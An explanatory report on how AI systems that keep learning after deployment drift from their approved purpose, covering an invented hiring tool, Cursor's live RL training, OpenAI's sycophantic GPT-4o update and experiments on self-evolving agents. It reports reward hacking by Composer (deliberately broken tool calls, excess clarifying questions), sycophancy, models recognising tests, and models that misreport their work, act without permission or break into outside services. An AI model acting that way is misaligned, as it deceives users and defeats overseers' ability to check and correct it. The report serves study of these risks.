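# Keeping AI systems that go on learning within their approved purpose

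## What it means for a learning system to stay within its purpose

Developers train a machine-learning system by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Most systems keep the same weights once they are in use, but some providers keep training a system on data from its use. The version people use in June may then behave differently from the version someone assessed in January. That assessment covered a particular use, and the system can move beyond what the assessor examined through a series of small updates or because people start using it for other tasks.

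In an invented example, a software company sells a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs in shops. The company is the provider, the organisation that develops and supplies the system. A supermarket chain buys the tool and is the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work. The company trained its model on the old applications of people whom shops had hired, each paired with a record of how the person did in their first six months in the job. It held some applications back, tested the model on them, and compared the rankings of men and women and of different age groups. An assessor read the results and approved the tool. Recruiters now get a ranked list for each vacancy and decide whom to interview.

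### Locked models, periodic retraining and online learning

A locked model doesn't change after approval unless someone releases a new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, includes a practical test in its glossary: a locked model gives the same output each time it gets the same input.

With periodic retraining, the provider of the shop tool would collect a few months of new data, train a new version and test it before release. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), a process guide for machine-learning projects, calls for evaluating every update afresh and comparing it with previous versions. The earlier version in this comparison is the reference version.

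Online learning updates a system in service continually, or at short intervals, from the data its use produces. If a recruiter rejects an applicant at ten o'clock, for example, the system's weights may be different by noon. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) compares the life cycle of such a system with that of a frozen model. A frozen model is trained, frozen, evaluated and released, so evaluators test the same model that people later use. A model that learns in service is not frozen, and after six months its weights differ from those the evaluators tested, so their findings can go out of date.

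The line between retraining and online learning is not sharp. A provider that retrains every night and releases the result automatically is close to online learning. The practical difference is whether anyone has time to test an update before it reaches users. Most large language models, the kind behind chatbots, still stay fixed between releases. The technical reason, according to *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), is that training on new tasks tends to reduce a model's skill at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

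Weights are only part of a system, however. Suppose the provider adds a language model to the shop tool to read covering letters. The tool now has written instructions ("favour applicants who can work weekends"), a stored memory of recruiters' remarks, and perhaps a search function for looking up former employers. Changing any of these can change the rankings while every weight stays the same. Added parts can matter a great deal. Goemans and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown security flaw. Agents are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions with tools. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), lasting memory can change how an agent operates, and combinations of tools can take it beyond its documented uses. A system with a locked model may therefore not be locked itself.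 With a growing memory, the shop tool would fail the FDA's test even if nobody retrained it.

The distinction also affects repair. A provider can delete a bad remark from the memory, but a pattern that training has spread across the weights is much harder to remove, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that nobody knows how to do it reliably. The provider can instead roll back to an earlier version, but this also discards anything useful the system has learned since.

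### The parts of an intended purpose

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies this use in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

An intended purpose has at least four parts: a task, the system's users, the people it is applied to, and a setting. The shop tool's task is to rank applicants by how well they are likely to do the job. Its users are recruiters who read the applications themselves. It is applied to adults who want entry-level shop work, and the setting is the chain's stores in one country, where a person makes the final choice. Any of these parts can change while the others stay the same. If the chain starts automatically rejecting the bottom half of each list, the task has changed. If busy store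 managers take over from the recruiters and don't read the applications, the users have changed, and the protection the assessor was counting on is gone.

The provider defines the system's purpose, and the broader the definition, the fewer later changes count as departures from it. If a company describes its product as "support for hiring decisions", that covers hiring warehouse managers and airline pilots, even if the assessor saw test results only for shop applicants. If the description mentioned only shop applicants, using the product to hire pilots would clearly be a departure.

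### Four kinds of change

Scope drift is the movement of a system, or of its use, away from the intended purpose. A learning system can change without scope drift, and the shop tool shows why it helps to distinguish four cases.

The world can change while the model stays as it was. This is data drift. Write x for an application and y for whether the person turns out to do the job well. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a guide for radiologists, separates three forms, which carry over directly:

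- The distribution of x changes. An office employer closes nearby and the store gets applications from people with long administrative careers.
- The distribution of y changes. Wages rise elsewhere, stronger applicants leave the pool, and a smaller share of those remaining would do well.
- The relation between x and y changes. The chain installs self-service tills, and experience on a till stops predicting success.

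The FDA glossary uses the term "data drift" only for changes in the inputs, but a change in the relation between applications and their correct rankings is often the most damaging form, because applications that look familiar should now be ranked differently. This is a realistic worry in hiring. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (2026), a report on a research competition in matching skills to jobs, describes existing occupations as being "rapidly redefined". Data drift makes the tool less accurate at its approved task, which is not yet scope drift. It becomes scope drift if the job itself becomes a different one, such as packing online orders in a back room, and the chain keeps using the tool as before.

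The model can also change while its task does not. When the provider retrains it on newer records of job performance, the tool still ranks shop applicants by expected success but weighs their details differently. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, describe a model of hospital waiting times in which a patient's gender raised the prediction, lowered it or made no difference, depending on when they trained the model. A retrained shop tool could similarly begin to mark applicants down for gaps in their work history that it used to ignore. If the results stay within what the assessor accepted, the retraining is ordinary maintenance. If one group of applicants now fares much worse, the approval no longer describes the tool, even though its stated task has not changed.

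The third change is harder to notice. Six-month job records arrive slowly, so the provider chooses a faster signal, whether recruiters keep an applicant on the list or remove them. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) reports a live trial of a ranking model in which the researchers tracked a "keep rate", the share of displayed candidates whom employers kept. They used it as one measurement alongside separate ratings of relevance, whereas the invented provider retrains its tool on it every month. Each round of training moves the weights towards whatever predicts that a recruiter will click "keep", which may be a tidy layout, a familiar school or a place near the top of the list. Applicants near the bottom get no clicks because nobody scrolls that far, and the next round of training treats them as poor candidates. After a year the tool predicts recruiters'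 habits instead of doing its original task.

In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) explain why it is so tempting to train on clicks. Clicks are plentiful but weak evidence, while successful hires are few and come late. The feedback is also biased by what people were shown, since a jobseeker who does not apply for a post may not have seen it, may not have wanted it, may have expected to fail or may have been truly unsuited. They argue that higher click or conversion rates are good evidence that a recruitment marketplace is working, but cannot by themselves establish that it selects the right people. According to *Recital 12* of the EU AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system's objectives may likewise differ from its intended purpose. Scope drift occurs when training widens that gap after approval, even though the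 stated purpose has not changed.

People can also use the tool for something new. Suppose the chain needs to cut staff, and a regional manager runs existing employees through the tool to see who scores lowest. This is also scope drift because the use has changed, even though the weights, memory and instructions are the same as when the assessor reviewed them.

A check that works well on one of these changes can be useless on another. The table shows how three common checks apply to the shop tool.

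| Change | Locking the weights | Comparing new applications with those in the approval test | Tracking the keep rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world changes | No effect | Reveals a new mix of applicants, but not a new link between applications and success | May fall, if recruiters notice poorer matches |
| The model changes, the task does not | Prevents it | Reveals nothing | Gives an average, which can hide harm to one group |
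| A stand-in replaces the task | Prevents it, unless the approved version already had the fault | Reveals nothing | Rises, and looks like success |
| People find a new use | No effect | Reveals it only if the new people differ from past applicants | Reveals nothing if the new users keep and remove nobody |

The rising keep rate is the most misleading entry. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) sensibly suggests that an alarm should also sound when a model's quality improves for no plausible reason. A better test would compare the rankings with how people did in the job. However, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that true outcomes are often late, costly or missing. The chain will never learn how rejected applicants would have done unless it sometimes hires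 people from low on the list. The most direct check on the regional manager is a log of who runs the tool, on whom and for what decision.

### What locking a model costs

The obvious remedy is to forbid all change after approval. Test results then still apply to the model in use. If a rejected applicant complains in May, the company can rerun her application and get the same score she got in March. Recruiters' clicks cannot distort the rankings, because the model does not learn from them.

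Models that are not retrained tend to lose accuracy. Vela and colleagues trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from hospital operations, airlines, finance and weather, simulated releases at random dates, and measured how errors grew as the models aged. Quality fell in 91 per cent of the 128 pairings of model and dataset, even though the researchers had chosen data without abrupt shifts. That figure does not measure how large the losses were. Some models held steady for years, while others failed suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated, while a simpler linear model stayed accurate. The researchers concluded that data drift alone is a poor signal for when to retrain.

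Language models also get worse at predicting new text if they are not updated. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) compared two models on later news articles, one trained once, in January 2012, and the other updated every month. The first model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 30 per cent higher. They also tried calculating a future model from the weights of past ones, but no method reliably beat using the latest version.

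More updating is not always better. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) used records of 1.35 million loans to predict defaults among those issued from 2010 to 2018. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen loan that defaulted as riskier than one that did not, where 0.5 is guessing. A model that was never updated averaged 0.608. One retrained every year averaged 0.661, about 50% further above guessing. A third, retrained only once, when measured drift crossed a threshold, averaged 0.641, about three-fifths of the gain from yearly retraining, and its reliability varied least from year to year. Adjusting the original model's probabilities every year without retraining it made its reliability vary more than leaving it alone. The study covers only one set of loans, the uncertainty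 ranges for the variation in reliability overlap, and the trigger's settings were chosen using results from the same nine years, which makes the trigger look better than it should.

These results are strong evidence against a permanent lock, but much weaker evidence against locking a model between tested releases. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* argues that it is often better to leave a model alone while its loss of quality is small. The shop tool wrongly ranks some people low when it is out of date, but a careless update would also harm people. The provider has to measure both groups to know which is larger.

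Providers, deployers and regulators have five kinds of safeguard short of permanently locking a system. Limits on learning restrict which parts of the system may change, how far, and from what data. Monitoring tracks the system, its inputs and its use while it is in service. Approval of changes in advance lets a provider describe a set of future updates and have them assessed together, so that updates within the approved range need no new approval. Re-approval triggers are conditions, such as "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act, that require someone to have the system assessed again. Notice means telling deployers, users or the people on whom the system is used that the system or its use has changed.

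## Products trained on their users' reactions: Cursor's coding models and GPT-4o

Cursor is a code editor with AI models built in, and two of those models learn from what programmers do with their output. Cursor collects these reactions and retrains within hours, whereas the invented shop tool retrained each month on recruiters' clicks. Cursor's Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a task the programmer describes. OpenAI also trained on its users' reactions when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update was a single release that went through several rounds of testing, and OpenAI had to withdraw it within days.

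### How Tab learns when to show nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. A wrong suggestion is a distraction, so the model should suggest nothing when it has too little information. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, handled this in 2022 with a second, smaller model that scored suggestions using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot skipped any suggestion that scored below 15 per cent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that they wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions. They used reinforcement learning (RL), which gives each action a model takes a number, called the reward, and trains the model to make high-reward actions more likely.

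Their simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15. Showing nothing earns 0, so a model that maximises reward will make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 per cent. That threshold depends entirely on the two reward values. With rewards of 0.6 and −0.4, it would be 40 per cent, and programmers would see far fewer suggestions even though the product's description would be the same. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions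 elsewhere in the code.

Cursor turns these rewards into new weights with a policy gradient method. The policy, π(a|s), is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, where the situation is the state of the programmer's code. The method moves the weights in the direction

∇E[R] = E[R(s, a) · ∇log π(a|s)]

The last term is the change in the weights that would make the chosen action more likely. Because this term is multiplied by the reward R, an accepted suggestion changes the weights to make that suggestion more likely, while a rejected one changes them a third as much in the opposite direction. Averaged over very many suggestions, these changes raise the expected reward.

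The equation holds only if the suggestions came from the version now in training. After one update, the existing data describe the previous version's behaviour. Cursor therefore has to release each new version of Tab during training, rather than afterwards as with most products, to collect the next batch of data. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but are interrupted by fewer that they don't want. For example, if the old model's acceptance rate was 30 per cent (Cursor does not give the real one), then for every 100 suggestions it made, the number of rejected ones would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

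Acceptance is a fairly good measure of whether Tab serves its purpose, and a much closer one than a recruiter's click is of success in a shop job. But it doesn't measure what happens to the suggestion afterwards. Under the simplified reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75 even if the programmer deletes it a minute later.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments that imitate a programmer's computer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that the computer is the easy part to imitate and that the person directing the work is much harder. Training on real sessions removes the need to imitate either. One cycle goes as follows:

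1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved state of the model, to its users.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond to what Composer does.
3. Cursor's data systems take in billions of tokens (fragments of words and code) from these sessions and convert the responses into rewards.
4. Training adjusts all of the model's weights according to the rewards.
5. Cursor runs the new version through its evaluation suites, including its own test, CursorBench, to look for significant losses against the previous version.
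6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and collects data from it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This is online learning with a test before every release. The test has to fit inside the five hours, which leaves people little time to try out each version. The test could also miss a series of declines that are each too small to count as significant.

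Cursor reports the effect on Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users given the new version with that of users given the old one. The new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3 per cent faster. Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users or margins of error. The largest gain was in speed, and the other two were small. The share of edits that stay in the code can also rise for a bad reason, as one of Composer's faults shows.

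### Two faults in Composer's reward

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's live training.

To read a file or run a command, Composer issues a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the call was invalid. Composer then began to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. For illustration, if the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, a genuine attempt at a task with a 20 per cent chance of success gets −0.6 on average. A broken call gets no reward or penalty, because the example is removed from the data. Each failed attempt makes further attempts at such tasks less likely and other behaviour more likely, and broken calls were one kind of behaviour that was never penalised. Jackson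 and colleagues call the breakage deliberate, but this mechanism does not require intention. They fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures. They do not say how they discovered it.

The second fault was that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is vague, but the reward never discouraged it from asking more. Composer's rate of editing code fell steeply. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate settled.

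Tab's reward has the same feature, since showing nothing also earns 0. This is intended in Tab, because a tool that interrupts people should hold back when it is unsure. But a programmer who asks an agent for an edit wants the edit, and an agent that keeps replying with questions is drifting away from its task. The surviving-edits measure would not reveal this drift, because if Composer attempts only safe edits, a larger share of them will survive, and the measure will improve while the product does less of its job. The fault showed up in the editing rate, which measures how often Composer makes edits at all.

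### Whether real users make gaming harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step from collecting the data to computing the reward may have a gap. But they argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and that each attempt at gaming it becomes a bug report.

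The argument depends on the condition in that last sentence, and neither of Jackson and colleagues' own cases met it. Users who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Users who got questions instead of edits supplied rewards that led the model to keep asking questions. In the case where Jackson and colleagues do explain the discovery, employees were monitoring a number that the reward did not adequately reflect. A weaker form of the claim still holds, because the developer of a live product has many measurements besides the reward. A model that games the reward will often disturb one of them, which makes gaming easier to catch for a developer who is looking.

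Coding also suits this kind of training because bad code often fails quickly, and Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But a security hole can sit unnoticed for months in code that the programmer has kept and, in effect, approved. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Users would then give feedback less often, but on a finished result. The company is also exploring versions of Composer adapted to particular organisations. Each version would learn from its own users, so a general test suite would reveal less about it.

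Code that fails to run shows the user that something is wrong. Conversation has no equivalent check, so someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit their job may like a bad answer and go on liking it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in just under a year. OpenAI describes how it makes these updates in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers first train the model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. They test many small changes separately and combine the promising ones in a single new model, which goes through a final review.

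The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. The new model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode defines sycophancy partly as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look better without being better. By that definition, sycophancy is a form of reward gaming in which the reward is the user's approval.

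OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came four days after the release and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, published three days later, said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together the changes seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal rates a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs data rate the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A change that moves 10 percentage points of weight to the thumbs data passes its test because the candid answer is still ahead, by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. A second change of the same size also passes when tested alone. With both changes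 in place, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

The final review could have caught the combined effect. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions before release, generally looked good, but none of those used in the release process tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users seeking direct harm. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their worries were about tone and style, and no tester explicitly named sycophancy.

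OpenAI released the model because its test results were good, although a few people were uneasy about it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was unlikely to come out differently, because it used thumbs ratings and users' preferences to check a model whose training had just given more weight to thumbs ratings. The test shared the fault of the training signal, so it added little evidence that the model was good.

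The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage, internal signals and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This was a quick repair that did not change the model's weights. On Monday, OpenAI began a rollback that replaced the weights with those of the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was possible because OpenAI still had an earlier version that it was willing to serve.

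The GPT-4o episode gives some support to Cursor's claim about real users but also raises a serious objection to it. Users helped expose the fault within three days of the release starting, and OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up. But users had also liked the same model in the A/B test and had supplied the thumbs data that helped cause the problem. People who complain in words give a developer different information from people who press a button after a pleasant reply, and only the button presses went straight into the reward.

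OpenAI wrote that people had also started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a main focus. Flattery does little damage in a birthday poem, but it can hurt someone who is asking for personal advice. The update made the model more agreeable just as more people were asking for such advice, and a review designed around the previous year's use would have missed the part of the risk that came from this change.

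### Why this was not online learning

OpenAI trained and tested the GPT-4o update as a separate version before releasing it. Like most language models, GPT-4o stayed fixed between releases, so pressing thumbs-down did not change the model that had given the answer. Developers used the feedback later, when they trained the next version.

This distinction affects how a developer can repair a fault. OpenAI started its rollback about four days after it started the release. At Composer's fastest pace, a developer would have released about 19 more checkpoints in that time, each trained on conversations with the one before. Restoring the previous checkpoint would achieve very little, so the developer would have to work out when the fault began and discard everything since. Cursor dealt with its own two faults by repairing the reward and letting later training undo the habit. Jackson and colleagues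 do not describe a rollback.

Another reason to keep weights fixed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, is that hostile users could easily make a model racist if it updated every time it got feedback. The usual precedent is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and advertised as getting smarter through conversation. Users fed it racist and sexist material, it soon began posting similar material, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a research executive at the company, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness Microsoft had not foreseen. Some of the worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user told it to, and Microsoft never published how much of the rest came from learning. Tay is therefore better evidence of how strangers will abuse a chatbot than of how quickly feedback can corrupt a model's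 weights. It also differs from GPT-4o, whose users were not attacking it when they gave its flattery a thumbs-up.

### What became of OpenAI's promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release. This would apply even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even if the A/B results were good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models in future and explain their known limitations.

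The clearest later sign of a working gate came on 28 September 2026. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account that the model sometimes misreported what it had done, continued tasks without asking permission, and tried to reach outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. The comparison with the model's predecessor was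 important to the decision. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the new model did worse on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting its actions.

In April 2025, OpenAI let good results elsewhere outweigh a doubt about a model's behaviour. In September 2026 it did not, which is the change it had promised. But this is weaker evidence on the hardest part of the promise, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed existing tests. The sycophantic GPT-4o passed every formal test, so OpenAI could have blocked it only by acting on a few testers' discomfort. Nothing OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6.1 Astra shows whether the company would now block a model on those grounds.

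The 2025 episode is probably not the only cause of the stricter gate, either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and, at the same time, raised its thresholds for alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the series, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, because OpenAI was by then worried about what its models might do before release.

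With a gate of this kind, a worse result than the reference version's does not automatically stop a release, even on a form of honesty, because somebody decides how much worse is too much. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes two later models that took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI still released them in November 2026, with added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

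The promise about notice is harder to assess. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log and a separate page on deception about such obstacles, which is more than users got in April 2025. But OpenAI already published system cards for major launches then. The promise that matters for gradual drift was about the small updates between launches, and a system card for a major launch contains little information about those.

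### Keeping an update close to an earlier version

A release gate examines a model after training. Developers can also limit how far training moves the model in the first place, by adding a penalty for departing from a reference version. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the new model and π_ref is the reference version. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how different the two models' responses are. For one prompt, it is the sum over all possible responses of π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours responses that the reference version rarely gave. The number β sets how large the penalty is for diverging from the reference version.

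Suppose the reference version gives a flattering reply to a prompt 10 per cent of the time, and a new reward gives 1 for flattery and 0 for candour. The policy that maximises the formula gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β). Flattery rises to 23 per cent of replies with β at 1, 45 per cent with β at 0.5, and 94 per cent with β at 0.2. The penalty reduces the damage from a bad reward, but the reward still pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and somebody has to choose β without knowing how bad the reward is.

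The divergence also measures the size of a change in behaviour, whereas people care about its consequences. A model might go from endorsing a dangerous plan 1 per cent of the time to endorsing it 99 per cent of the time, but only on one prompt in a thousand. The divergence would be about 4.5 on that prompt but only 0.0045 averaged over all prompts, and a developer watching the average could not distinguish the change from a slight rewording of every answer. Tab's switch to making a fifth fewer suggestions was a large change that Cursor wanted, but a strong penalty on divergence would have hindered it.

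The penalty's effect depends on which version of the model serves as the reference. If that version already flatters people, the penalty helps preserve the flattery. If the developer replaces the reference after every release, the penalty limits how much the model can change each time but not how much it can change in total. A penalty on the model's responses also doesn't limit what people ask it to do, so it could not have stopped users from turning to ChatGPT for personal advice.

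Cursor's posts on Tab and Composer do not mention a KL penalty, and neither do OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update. Both companies may still have used one. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a KL penalty, and many developers consider it standard. Jackson and colleagues describe a different precaution, which is to train Composer on data from the current checkpoint, or very nearly, because older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Fresh data make each step more accurate but do not limit how far the model might move over a few hundred steps. Cursor has not said whether it compares Composer with any version older than the last one.

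## AI agents that learn from their own experience

Cursor changes Composer by retraining its weights. An agent can also change without retraining, like the hiring tool with a growing memory. Agents often make such changes themselves by editing files they keep from one task to the next. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a model, a memory, a set of tools and a workflow (the sequence of steps and instructions it follows). Experience can change any of the four.

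Suppose a shoe shop uses a customer-service agent. The shop can retrain the model on last month's conversations, which changes the weights. The agent can store a note that customers who got refunds left five stars. It can write and save a small program that looks up a customer's orders and address. It can also add a line to its own instructions, such as "always offer a solution in the first reply".

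A test of the model alone would detect only the retraining. To detect the effects of the note, the program and the new instruction, a tester needs to run the whole agent with its current files, on tasks that lead it to use those files.

### Which products update their weights

In late 2026, most commercial agents that learn do so by writing things down. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback. Cursor's Tab and Composer are the clearest examples of products whose weights change within hours of use.

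Microsoft's Foundry platform lets customers use reinforcement learning to train some models on their own organisation's data, Dotson (2026) reported in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*. This is closer to periodic retraining than to online learning. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* advertises agents that learn from every task, failure and correction, which could mean either updating the model's weights or storing memories.

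Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups built around some form of learning after deployment. It predicts that changes to memories and instructions will spread first because they need few resources and are easy to inspect and reverse. Routine weight updates raise harder problems, such as forgetting, poisoned data and rollback.

### The argument that evaluations expire

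To show how an evaluation can come to describe a model that no longer exists, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's post of January 2026 uses CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. Evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting security flaws, and writes secure code by default. It then goes into service, and its weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. The post describes three things that could happen over the next six months:

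- CodeBot becomes more capable. Security researchers discuss flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them.
- Its refusals weaken. Programmers who object to a refusal often do have a good reason, so a model that learns from user satisfaction starts to give way whenever someone objects.
- It learns to recognise tests. Formal wording and systematic probing come to signal an evaluation, and CodeBot behaves more cautiously when it meets them.

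None of this requires an attacker. The post adds that nobody could say when CodeBot had become a new version, because there is no natural boundary between a million small updates.

The post makes this argument without reporting measurements. Evidence from other work is stronger for some of the scenarios than for others. *Learning on the Job* (2026) provides evidence of growing capability. It gave agents with frozen weights a memory of rules drawn from earlier tasks. On a set of simulated banking tasks, agents that learned from corrections succeeded up to 2.6 times as often as agents without the memory. Several groups have measured weaker refusals. The scenario about recognising tests has the least support, because those groups counted unsafe actions and did not check whether agents had learned to tell a test from ordinary work.

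Deleting a bad memory works only if someone can recognise it, and in several of the experiments every stored memory looked fine.

Data drift can also make an evaluation of a frozen model out of date, and *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that frozen models are therefore not safer than models that keep learning.

### Experiments on agents that change themselves

Shao and colleagues tested all four parts of an agent. To test the weights, they examined models that had trained themselves by inventing coding tasks and trying to solve them. All of them became less safe on standard tests of harmful requests, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. In longer runs, checked every ten training steps, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its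 starting level.

The memory experiment used an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open coding model. The agent worked on a set of real software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before the three rounds, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With access to its notes, it refused 54.4 per cent and produced the harmful code for 20.6 per cent, up from 0.6 per cent. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material raised refusals only to 66.9 per cent.

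A change of workflow had a similar effect. An automatic optimiser spent 20 rounds improving the steps that a coding agent followed. In the resulting workflow, the agent made three independent attempts and a final step combined them. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The final step also favoured detailed answers, and a detailed answer to a harmful request is usually worse than a vague one.

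Some of the damage was sudden. Shao and colleagues also ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. Ten queries is a small test, but a monthly review could easily miss a change this sudden.

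In their tests of tools across eight models, agents that wrote a tool for one task and then met a riskier task behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases. They did not compare these agents with agents that wrote no tools, so the result shows that the tools agents write for themselves are often faulty, but it doesn't show that learning made the agents worse.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents built on seven models collect memories from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful instructions. With every model, the agents carried out more of these instructions than they had without the memories. Because a longer prompt can itself disturb a model, the researchers also tested five of the models with extra instructions of the same length in place of the memories. The table gives the percentage of harmful web-browsing instructions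 that the agents carried out.

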